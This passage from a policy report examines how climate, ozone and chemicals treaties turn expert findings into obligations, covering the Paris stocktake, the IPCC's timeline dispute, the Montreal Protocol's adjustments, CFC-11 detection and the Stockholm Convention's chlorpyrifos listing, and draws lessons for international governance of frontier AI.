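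Two less conspicuous duties connect science to governments more tightly than the stocktake does. Article 13 requires countries to compile their emissions inventories with methods that the IPCC has accepted and the conference has agreed. This makes the scientists' work on methods part of a binding obligation, but not their findings on how far emissions should fall. Governments must also explain how the stocktake informed their pledges. This comes close to a duty to respond to the science, but governments are responding to an outcome they negotiated themselves, and the IPCC's report reaches them only through that outcome.

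The Article 15 committee can act on its own initiative when a country fails to submit a pledge or a compulsory report. Rules that governments adopted in 2018 bar it from examining the quality of the pledge. C2ES (2025), an American climate think tank, lists the committee's start and the first reports under common rules among the achievements of the Paris Agreement. Climate policy therefore has all six steps from a finding to a consequence, but the last is little more than publicity. A government can also leave the agreement on a year's notice, as the United States did in January 2026.

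### How 1.5°C entered the treaty

In Copenhagen in 2009, governments could not agree on a limit for global warming. They settled on 2°C in Cancún a year later, although small island states and many of the poorest countries wanted 1.5°C. As a compromise, governments agreed to review periodically whether 2°C was adequate, and the first review, from 2013 to 2015, had to consider 1.5°C as well.

The conference split this review into two parts. One group of delegates negotiated conclusions, while a "structured expert dialogue" let delegates question scientists without negotiating. According to UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015), 53 experts gave 60 presentations between June 2013 and February 2015, and delegates asked about 260 questions. Most of the experts came from the IPCC, and some attended every session.

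The organisers based guiding questions on governments' written submissions and sent the questions out in advance, as *A new science-policy interface* (Fischlin, 2016) describes. They wanted presentations to take up only a third of the 34.5 hours available. Presentations took longer than that, but discussion still took up more time, and delegates were able to ask follow-up questions.

The exchanges also made clear that scientists could not settle what counts as dangerous climate change. Chris Field of the IPCC told delegates that this requires value judgements about which impacts to avoid, for whom, and with what probability. Scientists could describe the likely damage at 1.5°C and at 2°C, but governments had to decide how much to accept.

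Fischlin and a fellow co-facilitator condensed the discussions into ten messages. According to AirClim (2015), they rejected as inadequate the idea of 2°C as a "guardrail" below which everyone would be safe, because serious impacts were already occurring. They proposed calling it a "defence line" instead. They wrote that the science on the 1.5°C limit was "less robust", but that governments should push the line as low as possible. In December 2015, governments agreed in Article 2 of the Paris Agreement to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

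Fischlin, who is not a neutral judge because he co-facilitated the dialogue, writes that its report served as a basis for the Paris negotiations. The vulnerable countries would have pressed for 1.5°C without the dialogue. They had argued for years that 2°C was too high, as EcoEquity's *The 2C warming limit* (2015) points out. According to the campaign group Climate Action Network (2015), the delegates who were meant to draw political conclusions from the dialogue had not reached clear ones by November 2015. The dialogue probably helped mainly by giving vulnerable countries an official document to cite, which made it harder for others to treat 1.5°C as only a bargaining position. The review clause mattered at least as much, because it forced governments to reopen the temperature goal just before they negotiated a treaty, though many would have preferred to leave it alone.

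### The dispute over "welcoming" a report

In Paris, governments also invited the IPCC to write a special report on 1.5°C of warming by 2018. Delegates approved its summary line by line in South Korea in October 2018. *Global Warming of 1.5°C* found that, on pathways with little or no overshoot (a temporary breach of the limit), carbon dioxide emissions would fall by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

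Two months later, SBSTA took up the report at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland. Most delegations that spoke wanted to "welcome" it, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. SBSTA works by consensus, so the session ended without any text on the report. In the final conference decision, governments welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited one another to use it. When SBSTA returned to the subject in Bonn in June 2019, delegates thanked the IPCC and closed the item without endorsing the findings.

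The four objectors were IPCC members, and the panel's member governments had approved the summary by consensus in October. The United States said at the time that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. This weakens the case for giving governments a role in drafting, since approving a scientific text evidently did not commit them to welcoming it or acting on it.

The practical damage was smaller than the outcry at the time suggested. No obligation depended on the verb, and 1.5°C became the usual yardstick for national policy anyway. By 2023 governments were willing to "welcome" the IPCC's sixth assessment and to note several of its findings "with alarm and serious concern". But the episode did show that any government can block a report if the receiving body needs consensus even to acknowledge it. The stocktake partly removes this problem because the treaty requires the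 conference to consider the best available science.

### From a 60 per cent cut to the 2025 pledges

The first stocktake ended in Dubai in December 2023. Before it, the European Union (2023), citing the IPCC's sixth assessment, wrote that the world would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035, compared with 2019, to keep 1.5°C within reach. The EU wrote that the outcome "must include a commitment to this trajectory".

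Governments included both figures in the decision, UNFCCC's *First global stocktake* (2023), but they only "recognized" that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires such cuts. They "encouraged" one another to submit pledges aligned with 1.5°C "in the light of different national circumstances". They also recorded that the pledges then in force fell far short and would cut emissions by 2 per cent by 2030, or by 5.3 per cent if poorer countries received the support on which some of their pledges depended.

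The pledges due in 2025 ran to 2035, so the 60 per cent figure is the relevant benchmark. The UNFCCC projected that the pledges announced by that November's conference in Belém, Brazil, would cut emissions by 12 per cent, according to Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Levies on High-Emitting Activities*. This is a fifth of the cut that governments had recognised as necessary two years earlier. In Belém, governments repeated both figures (UNFCCC, 2025) and set up two voluntary initiatives to speed up progress.

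The new pledges also had little effect on projected temperatures. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), an annual comparison of pledges with temperature goals, concluded that they had "barely moved the needle". It put warming this century at 2.3–2.5°C if countries met their pledges in full, down from 2.6–2.8°C a year earlier. But a change of method accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement, and the coming American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel another 0.1°C.

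UNEP's latest estimate, from October 2026, uses a new benchmark because warming can no longer be limited to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the condition attached to the 43 and 60 per cent figures. The new benchmark is the "lowest possible" overshoot, in which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), this requires a cut of 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, while current pledges would deliver 11–15 per cent.

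The UNEP text in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) puts the 2035 gap at the equivalent of 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, assuming that countries carry out even their conditional pledges in full. The gap to a pathway that stays below 2°C is 6 billion tonnes. Global emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes. The 16 billion figure is lower than the 25 billion that UNEP would have reported against last year's 1.5°C pathway only because the benchmark changed.

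UNEP also counted new pledges from only about two thirds of countries. Submitting a pledge is one of the few things the treaty clearly requires of every party, so even the binding part of the cycle has worked imperfectly.

Defenders of the Paris Agreement can point to a long-term fall in projected warming. Governments wrote in Dubai that some projections before 2015 had pointed to 4°C of warming, against 2.1–2.8°C if countries carried out the pledges in force in 2023. Part of this improvement came from cheap solar and wind power, which grew faster than even optimistic forecasts, and it is hard to say how much the pledges contributed to that growth. The next round of pledges is easier to judge, and the first stocktake gave everyone a public figure to measure it against. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, found that its estimate based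 on 2030 and 2035 targets remained at 2.6°C and that governments had "failed to meaningfully improve the outlook".

### How courts turn science into legal duties

Governments left the size of each country's cut open, but judges have begun to narrow the choice. The IPCC's fourth assessment, published in 2007, indicated that developed countries would need to cut emissions to 25–40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020. The range was not binding, but in 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands relied on it when upholding an order that the Dutch state cut emissions by at least 25 per cent by the end of 2020. Urgenda, an environmental group, had brought the case, and the state's legal duty came from human rights law. Elsewhere the range remained advice, and governments noted in Dubai that developed countries had not achieved it.

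In July 2025, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, issued an advisory opinion on the duties of all states on climate change. The General Assembly had requested it after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. The opinion does not bind governments, but it interprets treaties and customary law that do.

The judges relied mainly on the IPCC's reports and treated them as the best available science on climate change. They then considered what governments had agreed at later conferences, including the Dubai stocktake decision, in which the parties "resolved" to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C. The judges concluded from these decisions that 1.5°C had become the Paris Agreement's primary temperature goal, even though the treaty mentions 2°C first.

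That conclusion affects what a government may pledge. According to the judges, a party's discretion is limited because its pledge must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal. The government must also exercise due diligence, which means doing what can reasonably be expected of a state with its means and responsibilities. The judges called this standard stringent because they concluded from the science that the threat is serious. They also found a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate, which applies even to countries outside the Paris Agreement. A state that breaches its duties may have to stop the conduct and, where someone can show a sufficient causal connection, pay compensation.

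The opinion does not assign any country a percentage, and a government can ignore it without an immediate penalty. Its main use will probably be in national courts, where claimants can cite it against a weak climate plan. It also gives new importance to conference language that seemed harmless when diplomats agreed to it. This could backfire, because governments that expect judges to quote a decision have more reason to fight over every verb in it, as four of them did in Katowice when much less was at stake.

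### Whether the next reports will be ready for 2028

The second stocktake concludes at the climate conference in November 2028. In Dubai, governments "invited" the IPCC to consider how best to align its work with that date. The invitation is not binding, and the IPCC's member governments decide its timetable by consensus. They have been unable to agree on a timetable for the seventh assessment's three main reports, one from each working group.

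In October 2026, governments meeting in Addis Ababa failed for the sixth time in a row to agree a timeline for the IPCC's seventh assessment report (AR7). Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* quotes observers who recalled that governments had agreed the previous two work plans "with little difficulty".

Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. They argue that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of review and let more countries take part. These concerns are reasonable, because the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025 and a government with few climate specialists will struggle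 to review three very long drafts in quick succession. But some of the objectors also export large amounts of oil and gas and would gain from a stocktake with less new science, though nobody outside their delegations can say how much this influences their position.

Delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed the choice to four schedules, described in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). On the fastest, the three reports would appear in May, July and September 2028. On the slowest, the science report would appear in May 2028 and the report on cutting emissions in July 2029. Even on the fastest schedule, only the science report would be ready for the experts' discussions in the technical phase of the stocktake, which ends in June 2028. The other two would be ready for the final political negotiations. The report on cutting emissions, which bears most directly on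 the pledges, comes last in all four schedules.

The dispute also threatened the IPCC's funding. Governments left Addis Ababa without a budget for 2027 and did not agree one until 4 December, at a resumed online session. They put off talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on climate science, told *Le Figaro* that the work can continue, "but under very difficult conditions".

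According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned in April that publishing all the reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he is right, the postponement has already made full alignment impossible, though delegates in Singapore could still choose one of the faster schedules. If the reports are late, governments will have to judge their progress in 2028 largely from an assessment the IPCC completed in 2023.

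The stocktake had made it harder for governments to exclude the science by refusing to acknowledge it. It had also made the reports' publication date more important, and governments still controlled that date. Whatever the objectors' motives, the treaty requires a review every five years but has no rule to ensure that the reports needed for the review are published in time.

### What carries over to AI

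Governments have not agreed on a goal for AI, so the UN Panel's findings cannot show that they are missing one. They also have no system of pledges to revise in response to those findings, so a global stocktake of AI would have nothing to add up. Climate negotiators also had a common unit, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted. AI safety has no such unit, and only a few governments have jurisdiction over frontier developers.

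At Cancún, governments that could agree only on a weak promise set a date for reviewing it and named the stronger alternative in advance. This approach requires neither a common unit nor a strong starting commitment, so governments could also use it for AI. In the "common understandings" due in 2027, they could promise to encourage independent testing of frontier models and agree to consider by 2029 whether to require it, with the UN Panel's reports as a compulsory input. They could also adopt the Paris cycle's duty to explain, requiring each government with frontier developers to state how the latest report had affected its policy. The Paris cycle's five-year intervals would be much too long for AI, but the Panel's annual reports would allow more frequent reviews.

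A structured dialogue would be easier still, because it requires no treaty or pledges. The climate dialogue gave delegates more than 34 hours with the experts over almost two years, whereas the programme in Geneva allotted one hour to presenting the Panel's report. Even one day discussing who tests frontier models, with written questions in advance and a public record of the answers, would let governments find out what the evidence supports before they negotiate. The Panel would need more money and staff for this.

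Climate reporting's common methods are harder to copy for AI. The IPCC develops the methods for counting emissions, but the UN Panel may only synthesise existing research. Another body, perhaps one that writes technical standards, would have to define what counts as a serious AI incident or an adequate outside test before governments could report on either in a comparable way.

The UN Panel's report is due every year and does not need governments' approval, so a few states could not delay it as they have delayed the IPCC's timetable. They could still withhold funding from the Panel or oppose its renewal in 2027.

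Judges could use the Panel's findings without waiting for an AI treaty, for example to decide whether a developer in a negligence case should have known about a risk. They would have far fewer international agreements to interpret than the ICJ had on climate, where governments had adopted treaties and conference decisions over three decades.

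## Adjustable treaty limits: how ozone science tightened binding rules

Under the Paris cycle, each government decides how far to tighten its own pledge. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, can tighten one another's legal limits, by vote if necessary, after expert panels report. Within about five years of signing, they had used this power twice and turned a planned halving of the main ozone-depleting chemicals into a ban.

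Those chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. According to a 1989 paper for governments, held in the meeting records of the Ozone Secretariat (the UN office serving the treaty), a 1 per cent loss of ozone might cause a 3 per cent rise in non-melanoma skin cancer.

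### How a finding becomes a new limit

Since 1990, Article 6 has required the parties to assess the treaty's controls at least every four years, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6*, they must convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels have a year to report. Governments therefore have to consider the science on a schedule, but they do not have to tighten the controls.

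Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol allows the parties to change its limits "based on the assessments made pursuant to Article 6" (1987 text, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*). Parties must receive any proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those present and voting can adopt the change, which binds every party, including those that voted against it. The change normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it.

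The two-thirds majority originally had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the biggest users a strong position. The Ozone Secretariat records that governments agreed in London in 1990 to replace this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among the other parties. Either group can block a change, but no single state can. The parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, but the possibility of a vote still matters because a lone objector knows that the others can go ahead without it. In Katowice, by contrast, four governments could prevent the climate conference from welcoming a report.

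An adjustment can change only the amounts and dates for chemicals the treaty already covers. To add a chemical or create a new institution, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Adjustments can also take effect much sooner. The London adjustments of June 1990 took effect in March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), but the amendment adopted at the same meeting did not enter into force until August 1992. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), took more than two years to enter into force, and the United States ratified it only in 2022.

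The 1987 text also made the cut to 50 per cent automatic unless two thirds of the parties, representing two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise in light of the scientific assessments. A deadlock would therefore have produced the stricter limit, whereas in most international negotiations, including those on AI, a deadlock leaves things as they are.

### Three panels that do not recommend policy

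Three panels now supply the evidence. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the state of the ozone layer and the atmosphere. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how ozone loss affects human health and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) examines whether industry has workable substitutes and what they would cost. The scientists' next major assessment should appear at the end of 2026, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

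Like the UN Panel, TEAP has a non-prescriptive mandate. It "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy", according to its terms of reference in the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer*, and it does not judge the merit of national plans. Its evidence still directly informs binding limits because the parties must consider it. The UN Panel's mandate therefore does not prevent a similar link.

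Governments nominate TEAP's members, and the Meeting of the Parties, the treaty's decision-making conference, appoints them for up to four years. But no member may be a current representative of a party, and members may not take instructions from governments or companies. They write their reports by consensus and must reflect minority views. Delegates do not review the text line by line. This is evidence against the claim that governments commit only to findings they helped draft.

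Governments controlled the step between the first findings and the first decision. In 1989 there were four expert panels, because technology and economics still had separate ones. Terms of reference published by the Ozone Secretariat assigned a working group of the parties to merge the four reports and prepare recommendations. The experts described the problem and the available remedies, and government delegates turned both into proposals. The UN has no such working group for AI.

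### From a halving to a ban

The treaty limits a weighted quantity. A government multiplies its production of each chemical, in tonnes, by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential, which compares its effect with that of CFC-11. A hundred tonnes of CFC-115, for example, count the same as 60 tonnes of CFC-11. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. The baseline for the main CFCs was each party's 1986 level.

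| Decision | What scientists had found | Limits on the main CFCs in industrialised countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | CFCs could destroy ozone, and a hole had appeared over Antarctica, but its cause was still in dispute | Freeze from 1989; 20 per cent cut from mid-1993; 50 per cent cut from mid-1998 |
| London, June 1990 | CFCs were the main cause of the hole; even with full compliance, the 1987 limits would let atmospheric chlorine at least double | 50 per cent cut from 1995; 85 per cent from 1997; phase-out by 2000 |
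| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Ozone was also thinning over populated latitudes in spring and summer, when more people are outdoors | 75 per cent cut from 1994; phase-out by 1996 |

Developing countries had ten extra years to meet the original limits, and their final deadline for CFCs became 2010.

Governments signed the treaty in September 1987 without waiting for proof of what caused the ozone hole. An expedition was still collecting the Antarctic measurements that would settle the question. The governments accepted a moderate limit and agreed on how to revise it. The panels' reports, which *Assessment Panels* dates to 1989 and 1991, came out in time for the meetings in London and Copenhagen.

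The reports only partly explain why governments tightened the limits. In March 1988, after a panel organised by NASA had reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, the chemical company DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The technology experts reported in 1989 that industry could give up nearly all CFC use by 2000. Ministers in London therefore knew that the existing limits would fail and that a ban was feasible. The finding about harm would probably have had less effect without the one about feasibility. For AI, this suggests that someone should assess both the risks of the models and what outside testing or stronger safeguards would cost developers.

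### Money, trade and the compliance committee

A rule that lets a majority bind a minority gives reluctant governments a reason to stay out. The parties addressed this partly through the Multilateral Fund, which they created in London. Richer countries use it to cover the agreed extra costs of compliance in developing countries, such as converting a refrigerator factory. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on US$695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier periods.

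They also made it expensive to stay out of the treaty. The text, reproduced in *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987), has separate articles on trade with non-parties, trade between parties, and licensing. Parties may not trade the controlled chemicals with a country outside the treaty unless that country can show that it observes the same limits. A government that disliked an adjustment could withdraw, but it would lose its main suppliers and customers. Every country has since joined the treaty.

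A party that misses a limit comes before the Implementation Committee, a group of ten parties. Another party or the secretariat can refer the case, and governments can also report themselves. The committee looks for a way to bring the party back into compliance and makes recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend the party's treaty rights. In 1995, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine announced that they would miss the 1996 deadline. The parties agreed on a recovery plan with Russia and restricted its exports. Foreign donors helped pay to close its factories, and Russia stopped producing CFCs in 2000. The committee held its 76th meeting in Bangkok in July 2026, according to Seychelles Nation's *Montreal Protocol meetings in Thailand* (2026).

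The parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to figures the treaty's executive secretary gave in Kigali. But the committee relies mainly on figures from governments, so it is poorly placed to detect unreported production.

### How scientists caught a hidden source of CFC-11

CFC production for almost all uses should have ended everywhere by 2010. Old foam and equipment would keep leaking CFC-11 for decades, but the leaks should have shrunk each year, so the amount of the gas in the air should have fallen more quickly. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that the decline had instead slowed by about half after 2012.

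Scientists know roughly how fast sunlight breaks down CFC-11 in the stratosphere, so they can estimate emissions from its concentration in the atmosphere. Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions rose by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, from 54,000 in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, although governments had reported production close to zero since 2006. Changes in atmospheric circulation could have exaggerated the increase by as much as half, but they did not explain all of it in the team's simulations.

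The same measurements showed that the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent, which suggested a source in the north. In autumn, air samples from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii that were high in CFC-11 were also high in industrial gases from eastern Asia, a pattern that had not existed before 2013. The scientists considered whether old buildings might be leaking faster, but leak rates would have had to double in 15 years. They concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

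In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) narrowed down the location using two stations close to the Chinese mainland, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Both recorded spikes when polluted air passed over. The scientists used weather data to simulate how the plumes had travelled, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

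This explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Rigby and colleagues found no significant rise in the other regions they could observe, but many regions had no station near enough, so they could not tell where the rest of the increase came from. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had also investigated on the ground. In 2018 it exposed what EIA (2021) calls "massive illegal use" of CFC-11 by Chinese makers of polyurethane foam.

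Two months after the first paper appeared, delegates agreed to "definitively quantify, locate and halt these emissions", as IISD (2018) reported. That November, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3*, the parties asked the scientific panel to explain the emissions and TEAP to identify possible sources, with preliminary reports due the following year. They also asked every party to enforce the ban and report possible breaches. In 2019, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3*, they asked any party that learned from emissions data that it had exceeded its CFC-11 limit to explain the circumstances "without undue delay". This is close to a duty to respond, but it is worded as a request and has no deadline.

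Neither decision named China. According to Accelerate Magazine (2019), negotiators disagreed over whether to focus on accountability for the illegal production or on better procedures for the future. The parties never formally found China in non-compliance, but China inspected factories and announced tougher enforcement, starting before Rigby and colleagues published their results.

Global emissions of CFC-11 then fell sharply, by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and returned to about their 2008–2012 level. Emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level, and their fall accounted for roughly 60 per cent (± 30 percentage points) of the global decline.

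Publicity and Chinese enforcement most likely explain the fall in CFC-11 emissions, but the evidence is incomplete. Inspectors found far less illegal production than atmospheric measurements implied. Emissions of two related chemicals from eastern China began to fall one or two years before those of CFC-11, so some producers may have been cutting back before the first paper appeared. Foam made with the illegal CFC-11 may contain between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of it, which will leak out over decades.

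The case shows that science can check compliance with a limit as well as help to set it. But the scientists who raised the alarm had long-running measurements from public research networks and needed nobody's permission to sample the air, so they did not depend on the treaty's reporting system. Government reports alone would have shown them almost no production.

The parties have been slower to build on this success. Measurements can reveal that someone is breaking the rules, but governments still have to decide whether to identify who is responsible. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/3* expressed concern that levels of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that escapes from chemical plants, remained far higher than governments' reports implied. In Kigali in November 2026, the parties were still discussing the discrepancy. They requested more analysis and encouraged governments to share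 measurements voluntarily, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on proposals to strengthen the treaty's institutions.

### Was ozone an easy case?

Advocates of international control of AI have cited the ozone treaty for years. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposed a single institution to halt unchecked development of advanced AI, used the CFC phase-out as a precedent. The usual objection is that ozone was an easy problem because a few companies made the chemicals, substitutes existed, and the quantities were simple to measure. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* mentions several competing explanations for the treaty's success, including the manageable number of sources, profitable alternatives, financial aid and the parties' willingness to revise the rules. It is hard to say how much each contributed,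 because no one can observe what would have happened without it.

Frontier AI resembles the ozone case in having few major producers. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a handful of companies in two or three countries develop the most capable AI models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI involves more diverse actors than climate governance, which is true of the many businesses that build on AI models but much less true of frontier developers. This concentration may not last. An illicit trade supplied CFC-11 to foam makers long after the big producers had left the market. AI could spread faster, since anyone can copy a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

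The point about substitutes is partly hindsight. In 1987, industry had no ready replacements for many uses of CFCs, and the prospect of binding limits gave companies a reason to develop them. Some chemical companies could expect to profit by selling the replacements to their existing CFC customers. An AI developer that delays a powerful model has no equivalent product to sell and may lose customers to a rival. This difference is serious if governments aim to ban or halt a type of AI. It matters less if they want outside testing before release, since a developer can comply and still sell the model. Even with substitutes available, the Chinese foam makers did not comply with the CFC limits.

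AI is much harder to measure because it has no unit like the tonne. Regulators can measure the computing power used to train a model, but the same amount can produce very different capabilities as methods improve. Independent scientists can detect CFC-11 in Hawaii because the gas mixes through the atmosphere, but they have no similar way to detect a dangerous AI capability remotely. Outside testers have only the access that developers grant them.

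*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for enforceable commitments on AI. Both rely on inspectors, which is a sensible model for verification because inspectors can check for violations that air samples would not detect. The ozone treaty is still the better guide to revising a limit regularly as the evidence changes.

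The most important difference between ozone and AI may be what governments want, which the usual objection leaves out. In the preamble to the *Montreal Protocol*, governments named the elimination of ozone-depleting substances as their ultimate objective. Ozone loss threatened people in every country, and the American government had calculated that the health benefits of controls far exceeded the costs. CFCs offered no military advantage. Governments have no common objective for AI, and some expect economic and strategic gains from being ahead. Payments modelled on the Multilateral Fund could help poorer countries take part, but they would do little to persuade the two or three states where frontier developers are based.

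Trade restrictions might influence those states more, because AI developers want access to foreign customers. The ozone parties could restrict trade with outsiders because together they controlled most of the market. A group of AI-importing countries could similarly admit only models that had passed an outside test. But the group would risk losing access to the best systems, and it could not easily stop people from downloading models with public weights.

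The ozone treaty's timetable would also be too slow for AI, even with yearly reports from the UN Panel. An uncontested adjustment would take a year, with six months' notice of the proposal and another six months before it took effect. Developers can release several new models in that time. The parties to an AI treaty would need shorter periods or an emergency procedure, which the ozone treaty lacks.

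An AI treaty could borrow the Montreal Protocol's division between fixed duties and adjustable figures. The treaty might make parties require outside testing of frontier models. After considering the UN Panel's latest report, a qualified majority could then adjust how many days of access testers receive, or how long a developer must wait for their results. A new kind of obligation, such as a ban on a particular use, would need an amendment and fresh ratification. Governments would know before signing how far a later vote could bind them, which would make signing less risky.

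## Expert findings that take legal effect: chemicals, food safety and radiation

Parties to the ozone treaty can tighten a limit without fresh ratification, but they must amend the treaty to add a chemical. Adding a chemical is much easier under the Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on toxic chemicals. A committee of experts recommends a ban, governments decide whether to adopt it, and an adopted ban binds most parties unless they object within a year.

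Expert findings also gain legal force less directly. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a national food safety rule is presumed lawful if it conforms to an international standard, and experts supply the science for those standards. Many countries' radiation protection laws contain dose limits that an independent scientific body first recommended.

### How chlorpyrifos came to be banned

The Stockholm Convention covers persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic, break down slowly, build up in living things and travel far from their source. It initially covered 12 of these chemicals. It has 186 parties, but the United States never ratified it. Parties must eliminate the chemicals in Annex A and restrict those in Annex B.

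Any party can propose adding a chemical, and the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee then examines the proposal in three stages. Governments nominate the committee's 31 members, who must be experts in assessing or managing chemicals. The members try to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if they fail, as they did for the pesticide endosulfan.

The European Union proposed listing chlorpyrifos, a widely used insecticide, in 2021. The committee first applied the screening criteria in Annex D, which are persistence, accumulation in living things, long-range transport and harm. The annex gives benchmarks, such as a half-life of more than two months in water or two days in air, but members may also rely on other evidence. In January 2022 the committee agreed that chlorpyrifos met the criteria. If it had rejected the proposal, the EU could have resubmitted it and,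 after a second rejection, appealed to the conference of the parties.

The committee next wrote a risk profile to judge whether the chemical's spread was likely to cause enough harm that "global action is warranted". Under Article 8, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001), a lack of full scientific certainty must not stop a proposal at this stage. Even so, some members questioned the severity of the harm in September 2022, and the committee did not adopt the profile until its second attempt, in October 2023, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024).

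The last stage was a risk-management evaluation, which covers possible controls, their costs and the alternatives. The draft reported that 42 countries had already banned chlorpyrifos and that alternatives existed for every use. Several members wanted a ban without exemptions. China's member objected that the draft ignored the cost of alternatives in developing countries. The chair replied that exemptions needed a scientific basis, and Kenya's member asked how countries without research capacity were supposed to provide one. In September 2024 the committee recommended a ban with seven exemptions.

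Some members acted partly as delegates. Sierra Leone's member, who spoke of representing 52 countries, asked for an exemption for maize while still waiting for details from the ministry at home. Cameroon's member wanted an exemption for cotton. A working group had examined both uses and concluded that affordable alternatives were available, so the committee left out both exemptions.

Governments restored exemptions for the pesticide chlorpyrifos on 4 May 2025, when the conference of the parties to the Stockholm Convention agreed to eliminate it but allowed 22 exemptions, as Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention* reports. The exemptions cover pests on 18 crops, including cotton and maize, and four other uses. Some delegates complained that late requests bypassed the committee's scientific review, while others cited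 food security.

Only parties that notify the secretariat may continue to produce or use chlorpyrifos under an exemption, according to the English text in the Tractatenblad (2026), the Dutch government's treaty series. Exemptions normally expire after five years, but the conference can extend them. At the same 2025 meeting, the conference gave South Korea four more years for certain firefighting foams. It also added an exemption for aircraft to the existing ban on the plastics additive UV-328, the first time it had reopened a ban to add an exemption.

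The committee's record is still impressive. By September 2024 the conference had listed all 22 pollutants the committee had recommended, and in 2025 it added the three then up for decision. But government-nominated members may hold back a recommendation until it is likely to succeed. The committee reviewed short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, for ten years before recommending a ban. In practice governments have banned the chemicals the experts chose but have decided for themselves how many uses to still allow.

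### Who can refuse a Stockholm ban

If the parties cannot reach consensus on a new chemical, three quarters of those voting can add it, but a party that loses the vote can still opt out. The United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025) notified governments of the chlorpyrifos decision on 16 December 2025 and gave them until 16 December 2026 to declare that they could not accept it. After that date the ban binds every party that has not opted out, except those that have reserved the right to ratify each addition separately.

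The United Nations' *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* lists 18 parties, including China, India, Russia, Australia and Canada, that are bound by the addition of a chemical only if they accept it. Acceptance can take years. In 2009 the convention's conference of the parties adopted nine decisions adding chemicals. China ratified the additions in 2013, Russia accepted four of the nine decisions in 2016, and India accepted five in 2020. New Zealand, which would have been bound automatically, opted out of the additions in 2010 and withdrew its objection in 2016.

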